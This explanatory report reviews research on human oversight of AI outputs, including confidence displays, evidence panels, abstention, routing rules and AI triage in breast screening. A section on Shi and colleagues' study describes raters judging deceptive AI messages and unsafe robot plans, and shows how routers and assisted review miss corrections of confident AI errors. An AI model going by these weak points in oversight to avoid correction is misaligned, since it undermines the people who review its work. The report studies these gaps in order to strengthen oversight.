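The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because general caution pays off when half of the answers are wrong, but it can do harm when errors are rare. In the impersonal version, participants were right on 48.0% of the AI's wrong answers when the phrase was present and 32.8% when it was absent, a gain of 15.2 points. On the AI's right answers the phrase cost them 11.7 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. If those effects held at other error rates, the phrase would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong on more than

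$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 15.2} \approx 43\%$$

of the questions. The company loses ten times as much from a missed error as from a false override, which lowers this figure to about 7%. A random "It's not clear" would therefore barely pay for itself in the queue, where 8% of documents are wrong, and would lose money across the whole batch.

Small differences in wording can also change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on answers that began "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time. If a drafting system chooses its own wording, reviewers may react differently to two documents with the same risk. Allowing only a few fixed phrases, each tied to a measured error rate, would be safer.

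Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's information about its own errors reaches the reader. The probabilities that three models, now long out of date, gave to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. Under the normal-curve assumption from the previous section, a queue of the riskiest 10% of documents would contain about 37% of the errors if the company ranked documents by a score with an AUROC of 0.75, and about 17% if it ranked them by readers' impressions.

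Steyvers and colleagues also looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Readers were better at judging the AI's accuracy in these cases, but their own answers did not improve. Most of them didn't know the subject well enough to correct an error they suspected. When they replaced the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

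### Learning to correct a biased score

Reviewers see hundreds of scores, so they might learn to allow for a system that is always overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and were then shown the result. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence score meant. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an unbiased one.

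Li and Steyvers model a participant's reading of the score as

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The intercept $b$ represents general trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ represents how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between $v$ and the actual result. With the overconfident AI, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and $w$ rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. So participants at first treated 60% confidence as about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about a 32% chance.

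Participants found it much harder to learn what the confidence score meant when higher confidence made the AI more likely to be wrong. In that condition, 44% never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

A document reviewer would have a much harder time than these participants. Apart from its bias, the AI's score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99, so participants only had to find the right cut-off. Practice can correct poor calibration in this way, but it can't add information to a score that doesn't separate right from wrong. The AI was also wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in a few minutes. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 documents to see as many, which would take over 200 hours, and someone would have to tell the reviewer about any they missed.

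### A warning light based on other models

The warning can come from a source other than the AI that produced the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases. The treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the mean of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

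This is good evidence that a warning can improve experts' decisions, although the true effect could be small. But everyone in the treatment group received both the reminder and the light, so the trial can't show which worked. The light may have produced the whole gain, and the reminder may have reduced it by making physicians doubt themselves, as Schlicker and colleagues suspected in their experiment. Separating the two effects would have required one group with only the reminder and another with only the light. A company that copies only the light can't assume it will gain 7.6 points.

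The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to spot than real ones. Models often share real errors, but there is no particular reason why they would share errors that the researchers inserted. If all three rate a wrong recommendation at 95 out of 100, the physician sees a green light beside it and may dismiss a justified doubt. Taking the mean can also hide a single low rating. If two models give 95 and the third gives 20, the mean is 70, which might appear as amber or even green. Showing the lowest rating instead would keep it visible but would cause more false alarms.

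A light that is usually right can still lower the overall catch rate if reviewers relax when it's green. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without a light, 75% of those marked red and 25% of those marked green. If the light marks a share $s$ of the errors red, the overall catch rate is

$$0.75s + 0.25(1-s)$$

This is 65% if the light marks 80% of the errors red, but only 40% if it marks 30% of them. The light has to mark more than half of the errors to help. These rates are made up, but a large drop for unmarked errors is plausible, because the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes found one.

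### Highlighted words and ranges of answers

The evidence is mixed on whether highlighting helps reviewers decide where to look. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting by factuality made answers easier to check. In another study they cite, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people outside medicine eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Four groups saw different levels of detail about the AI's uncertainty: none, a single score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% in the group shown no uncertainty. The diagram made people check less often, opening the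 AI's links on 32% of questions compared with 56%, perhaps because it felt like a check in itself. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between the groups.

Shading may mislead partly because it usually reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. If the model could equally well have written "terminate" or "end", the word it chose would be shaded even though the choice is harmless. In the trademark example, "Trademarks" might not be shaded, because the model is repeating a word from the clause in its input. The scores in this study were also uncalibrated, and the participants were not experts. A lawyer might get more out of knowing which clause is doubtful.

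A range of answers is most useful when part of the range would change the decision. If the AI puts the liability under a contract at $80,000 to $120,000, and anything above $100,000 needs a director's approval, the reviewer should find out the exact figure. If approval is needed only above $500,000, the reviewer can move on. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on house valuation in which a plot of possible prices made people slow down and think more analytically.

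### Explanations, verdicts and evidence

The reasons in an explanation may be no more reliable than the answer they support. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the model chose an answer before writing an explanation for it, so wrong answers came with supporting arguments too. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about confidence.

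Explanations can mislead experts too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies of this. In one, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. In the other, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not reverse the loss. Explanations sometimes help people rely on AI more appropriately, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting.

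Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly compared explanations with evidence. Participants judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A separate AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of participants saw different parts of this output. The researchers focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the assistant was least confident, and where only 60.5% of its verdicts were right.

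| What participants saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing evidence without a verdict was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but it also led people to accept the assistant's mistakes. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, although the score was fairly well calibrated. Showing two opposing arguments made no difference whether the assistant was right or wrong, and participants may have ignored them.

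Other work supports showing evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages in fact-checking, and Jain and colleagues cite it as an earlier case where retrieval avoided over-reliance.

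A display that helps new reviewers may hinder them once they have more experience. In a later round, the same pool of participants had become more skilled, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them significantly on the 280 sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no assistance.

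Better displays also don't help with errors that never reach a reviewer. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people who had evidence decided the other 280. But about 125 of the assistant's roughly 236 errors were on sentences that people never saw, and these made up three-quarters of the errors that remained.

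### What to put on the reviewer's screen

The company should show the reviewer where the doubt lies by asking a specific question about a clause, such as "This clause depends on the definition of Trademarks. Does Exhibit A list the name?" The programmers who checked irrelevant things needed this kind of direction. Villavicencio and colleagues' results are a reason to leave out word shading and step scores, and to make sure the question points the reviewer to a source.

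The screen should also show the text that would settle the question, not just link to it. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used the AI's linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, but they opened a link on only 31% to 35%. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts, partly because these take less effort to check. The company should therefore put the definition beside the clause. It should copy the definition from the agreement rather than have the AI summarise it, since Jain and colleagues' evidence consisted of exact quotations. A list of defined terms is enough to trigger this display, so the definition can also appear in documents where the AI is confidently wrong, though it helps only if someone reads them.

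Finally, the company shouldn't display a score until it has tested whether the score separates wrong documents from right ones within the queue. Kim and colleagues' random phrases changed people's decisions although they carried no information, so a useless score could do the same. A score that worked well for selecting the queue may also be much less informative within it, because the queued documents all have similar scores. If the company thoroughly checked 300 documents from the queue, it would find about 24 errors. In most samples of that size, a useless score would have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, so only a result above 0.62 would be reasonably convincing.

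Even a score that passes may not improve decisions. Microsoft includes first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. If the score fails either test, the company can still use it to choose which outputs to review, without showing it to the reviewer.

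## Testing what people do with the cases the AI hands over

The running example uses a catch rate of 50% whether reviewers read all 10,000 documents or only the 1,000 that a score has picked out. Most research on escalation makes a similar assumption. Researchers collect the AI's answers and people's answers to the same cases separately, choose a rule for handing cases over, and then combine the two sets of answers on paper. If $A$ and $H$ equal 1 when the AI and the person are right, the simulated accuracy is

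$$P(\text{kept},\, A=1) + P(\text{handed over},\, H=1)$$

where $H$ comes from people who worked with no AI at all. This is cheap, and it lets researchers compare hundreds of rules on the same data. But the result is reliable only if people decide a case that an AI has handed over just as they would if the AI did not exist.

If reviewers caught 40% of the 80 errors in the company's queue instead of the assumed 50%, eight more would get through each month, costing the company $40,000.

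### Clinicians who know that the AI has abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, adapted from real patients. The condition has three common causes, which can occur in any combination. Pneumonia calls for antibiotics, heart failure for diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for steroids, so each patient required three separate treatment decisions. An AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each cause.

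The clinicians did the first three cases without the AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of the AI's scores or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers used the true diagnoses to hide the wrong scores and a few right ones, so that about 11% of the hidden scores were right. No real confidence score separates errors from right answers this well, so the experiment shows what people do when the AI's choice of cases to hand over is close to ideal.

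These are the results for the predictions that the AI mostly got wrong:

| | No AI | AI's answer shown | AI's answer withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions that clinicians failed to diagnose | 39% | 44% | 46% |
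| Absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Clinicians lost 12 points of treatment accuracy when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and withholding those answers recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. A simulation would have used the "No AI" column and predicted that clinicians would give 69 of every 100 needed treatments, but they gave 58.

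When a patient in this group needed a treatment, the AI's score nearly always wrongly favoured not treating. Clinicians who saw these scores missed 41% of the needed treatments, and clinicians who saw no score missed 42%, so hiding them did not help. The whole improvement came from hiding scores that wrongly favoured treatment.

Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was almost the same when the AI abstained (62%) as without AI (63%). But with abstention, clinicians missed more conditions that were present and wrongly diagnosed fewer that were absent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a hospital that checked only average accuracy would see no reason to investigate. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on treatments.

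The balance between the two kinds of mistake matters when one costs more. Suppose the company's reviewers must decide which of 100 contracts need an optional clause, and half of them do. Leaving out a needed clause costs $5,000, and adding a needless one costs $500. If reviewers made mistakes at the clinicians' treatment rates, the losses would be $87,500 with no AI, $116,250 if they saw its mostly wrong answers, and $115,250 if the system withheld those answers. Withholding the answers would raise accuracy from 52% to 58.5% but reduce the losses by less than 1%.

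Abstention still gave the best overall accuracy in the experiment. Both groups with AI saw the 107 of its 135 predictions where it was usually right. On those cases, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with abstention. Weighting these cases and the other 28 by number gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% with no AI, 75% with every score shown, and 77% with abstention. The abstention mechanism had access to the true diagnoses, and one without that access would presumably improve accuracy less.

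Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that it did not mean this before they could continue, but they may not have fully understood or remembered it. The diagnoses that the AI showed may also have come to mind more easily than the ones it withheld.

Missed treatments rose mostly among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, from 30% to 43%. Among those who had used one, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and included more physicians, so prior use may not explain the difference.

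### Why the same message helped with wildlife photographs

In an earlier experiment, people did better when they knew the AI had deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers balanced the set so that its answers were right half the time. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's answer, and 20 with both.

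People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when the message told them only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jabbour's clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred, yet they missed more treatments.

Showing people the AI's answer made them less accurate on photographs the AI had got wrong. Those who saw only its answer were right on 41.9% of these photographs, compared with 50.6% under the other messages. Relative to no message, seeing the answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when it was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. Without any help, people already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the photographs it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so more people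 could be swayed by a wrong answer than by a right one. The same could happen in any queue where people and the AI tend to find the same cases hard.

The difference between the two experiments may come from what else was on the screen. Each photograph needed only one answer, so a deferral appeared without other AI answers beside it. The clinicians saw a gap beside scores for other conditions, and a gap in a mostly complete list can look like a "no". A drafted contract is more like the clinicians' case, because the AI fills in most of the clauses and leaves one open. The company could require the reviewer to answer a direct yes-or-no question before approval, such as whether the agreement needs a non-compete clause. This might prevent the misreading, but neither experiment tested it. The participants and tasks also differed in many other ways, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific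 results will hold for other data and people.

Their figures also show why a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the cases in the queue. A typical volunteer was right on 96.1% of the photographs used to tune the deferral rule, which handed over about 1% of images. Participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs. The two groups were different people, but the gap is large enough that the company should measure its reviewers on documents from the queue.

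### How the mix of cases changes people's answers

A rule for handing over cases also determines how often people see each kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) gave 226 people 150 of the galaxy images that a deferral method had handed over, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Participants correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images showed one, 72% when half did, and 62% when 90% did.

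This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, which makes people worse at recognising whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two uneven groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants received no feedback that might have corrected their expectations.

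Uneven queues are likely in practice because deferral methods tend to hand over rare kinds of case. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, three methods each handed over about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

In the company's queue, 92% of documents are right. The prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will approve too many of the wrong ones, while the galaxy experiment suggests that after a long run of approvals they may start changing documents that were already right. Telling reviewers that about 8 in every 100 are wrong is easy and might reduce the second problem. To see which problem it has, the company would have to count separately how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct documents they change.

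Suppose the company wants to know whether hiding the AI's draft lowers the catch rate from 50% to 39%, a drop as large as the one in needed treatments. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it needs about 320 errors with the draft shown and 320 with it hidden. Its queue contains 80 errors a month, so the comparison would take eight months, and someone would have to check every document thoroughly to find the errors that reviewers missed. The company would get an answer much sooner by using documents with known errors.

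### Opportunity and risk

Handing a case to a person improves the outcome only if the person is right and the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October study, call the share of such cases the *opportunity*. The *risk* is the share where the person is wrong and the AI is right:

$$\Omega = P(H=1,\, A=0), \qquad R = P(H=0,\, A=1)$$

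When the person's answer is final, the opportunity $\Omega$ equals the AI's error rate times the catch rate, and the risk $R$ equals the share of correct outputs times the rate of false overrides. The net value of a review, as defined in the second section, is therefore $V = \Omega L - RM - c$. In the running example at a 1% error rate, $\Omega$ is 0.5% and $R$ is about 0.2%.

A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it. Its accuracy would be $P(A=1) + \Omega$, and its gain over the better of the two would be the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. That gain is $\Omega$, the share of cases only the person got right, if the AI is better overall, and $R$, the share only the AI got right, if the person is better.

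Shi and colleagues measured the opportunity and the risk with 416 online raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer was right on 62.5% of the items. Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The risk was 15.5% and the opportunity was 12.7%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%.

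Shi and colleagues also paired Sonnet with a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the held-out test items, a perfect choice between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with the raters. The raters were less accurate overall than either model, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes, as in the video experiments described earlier.

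The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% because they needed enough errors from both sides. A system that is right 99 times in 100 has far less room to improve, at most one percentage point. But its errors still cost the company $500,000 a month if nobody catches them.

### A steady average with fewer caught errors

Shi and colleagues tested two ways for an AI to help raters. In the first, Sonnet showed the rater up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but without its confidence levels. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

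With candidate answers, the share of Sonnet's errors on which raters gave the right answer fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With subtasks, the share of Gemini's errors that raters got right fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely moved, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and to 64.5% with the second. The published rates imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 items:

| Condition and model for comparison | AI errors that raters got right | Right AI answers that raters got wrong | Items raters got right |
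|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 155 | 625 |
| Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | 71 | 107 | 617 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 132 | 142 | 625 |
| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | 80 | 69 | 645 |

Help made the raters' answers more like the AI's. This prevented some mistakes, but also many of the corrections that made the raters worth consulting. A perfect router could reach 78.0% with Sonnet and unassisted raters, but only about 72.4% if the raters had seen the candidate answers.

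Raters were less accurate with help on some dangerous cases. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, they were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they became more accurate on safe plans, so an average over both kinds of plan would have hidden part of the drop.

Averages hide more as the AI improves. With error rate $p$, catch rate $d$ and false override rate $f$, the accuracy after review is

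$$p\,d + (1-p)(1-f)$$

At a 1% error rate, if the catch rate falls by 20 points, final accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, and a drop of about 0.2 points in the false override rate cancels that out. In the running example, the reviewer catches 50 of the 100 errors but wrongly changes about 20 correct documents, so 70 errors remain. A more passive reviewer who catches 30 errors and wrongly changes no documents also leaves 70. Accuracy is 99.3% in both cases, but the company loses about $260,000 a month with the first reviewer and $350,000 with the second, because a missed error costs ten times as much as a false override. If the company tracked only final accuracy, it could switch to a review screen that made its reviewer more passive and lose another $90,000 a month without noticing.

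The candidate answers helped so little partly because raters often chose the wrong one. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate on a dataset about deception, and 16% on one about which reply a person would prefer. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they probably found the wrong answer, or the reason beside it, more convincing. The subtasks often left raters little to work out themselves. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. Shi and colleagues think evidence without a verdict is a more promising starting point.

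These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish random assignment, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. They also tested only one form of help with each model, and the raters were not specialists. The AI helpers had no web search, but the models in the comparison had it on two datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, raters were 26.3 points less accurate with candidate answers.

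The scoring software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses to the culture questions because of their format, but only 0.08% of the responses with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers corrected the scoring. A company comparing two review screens could easily make the same mistake if one has a free text box and the other has buttons.

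A smaller study by an overlapping team suggests that help doesn't always reduce corrections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the first was statistically significant. In both studies, people gained most where the AI already had the right answer.

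### Why routers miss the corrections

Perfect routing would require knowing whether the person or the AI is right on each item, but in practice routing relies on confidence scores. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method, and pairing of raters with a model. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which overstates how well routing would work. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Some rules did better than that average. Across all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted raters reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for perfect routing, a gain of about one point out of a possible 12.

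Many of the missed corrections involved confident errors by the AI. Three of the routing methods missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on the datasets about safety and deception, but only 3% or 4% on the others. One of these methods compared the consistency of the AI's five answers with the agreement among the three raters, and chose the AI in a tie. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and the raters were right, but this method chose Sonnet's answer every time.

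Some routers almost always made the same choice. One rule for Gemini always chose the model, so it missed all 418 corrections that the raters could have supplied. A router like this can have good accuracy because the AI is good, so the company should also check how many cases its rule hands over and how many of those the reviewer improves.

Handing over the cases where a model is least confident can also give people cases on which they do worse than the model. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues found that the model was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%. These items were difficult, as the low confidence suggested, but handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy. On the full set, the best routing rule reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.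 People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so routing could have improved accuracy, but the model's confidence didn't identify those items.

When a router decides which cases go to human raters, giving those raters AI help can still do harm while losing most of its benefit. Help mostly improved raters' answers where the model was right, and a good router often uses the model's answer on those items anyway. On items Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that giving individual raters candidate answers lowered the combined system's accuracy by 7.2 points. The corresponding loss with Gemini's subtasks was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

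### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, so that experiments with different measures can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

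People and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$). One group of researchers used the same design for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

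The newer evidence on generative AI is similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though, because it matches the earlier analysis.

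These averages should concern a company whose AI is already more accurate than its reviewers, but they are weak evidence about escalation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Both analyses also pool overall performance, so they can't show whether people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

The experiments offer some support for giving people and AI different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments did this according to a fixed plan. Their average result was positive but could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because the experiments may have differed in other ways. The company could try dividing the work by having the AI draft the clauses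 and the reviewer record what each defined term means in the exhibits before seeing the draft.

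## A large-scale case: using AI scores to route screening mammograms

Most experiments on handing cases to people are short and use volunteers or written cases. In breast screening, however, radiologists have used AI scores in their everyday work, on the mammograms of several hundred thousand women.

Cancers are about as rare in breast screening as errors are in the running example. In a Swedish trial, women who had ordinary screening had 6.7 known cancers per 1,000. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the labour when the vast majority of images are normal. A programme can therefore save a lot of work by dropping the second reading for some women,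 while still having a person look at every image.

Screening programmes also learn about many of the cancers they miss. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Some of these cancers were invisible or did not yet exist at screening, so the count is an imperfect measure of readers' mistakes, but few organisations have one as good. The count shows that double reading misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) cites German data in which the programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

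A screening score estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer, unlike the confidence scores in the earlier examples, which estimate how likely the AI's answer is to be right. The closest thing to a confident error here is a cancer in an image with a low score.

### From a score to one reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), routed examinations. A commercial system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score.

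| AI score | Radiologists who read the images | Extra help or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Riskiest 1% of all examinations | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

Readers saw the score from the start but had to read the images before turning on the marks. Reading the images first gives some protection against wrong suggestions, which badly misled the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The reader then passed the examination as normal, recalled the woman for further tests, or sent a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Examinations that the software failed to process went to two readers, as before.

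Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the prevalence effect, showing readers the score to create a "beneficial bias". They expected readers to look harder when they knew cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10 from the version of Transpara that MASAI used. If the same share held in MASAI, screening found a cancer in about 1 in 13 of the examinations that had two readers, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest.

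The Norwegian study also shows that the score is weak on interval cancers, only 45.0% of which scored 10. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of these cancers, which two Norwegian readers had cleared, would have gone to a single reader with a score suggesting there was little to find. A newer software version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that people were already finding.

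### What the randomised trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
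|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers.

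The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but they did not show a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

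The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it also needs some care. With $D$ cancers detected at screening and $I$ interval cancers, this share is

$$\frac{D}{D+I}$$

Sensitivity rises when screening detects more cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed between screening rounds. With the AI group's 338 detected cancers and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on any fall in interval cancers. Without AI, some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. But most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and detection of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours did not increase, so the additional detections more likely reflect earlier diagnosis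 of cancers that matter.

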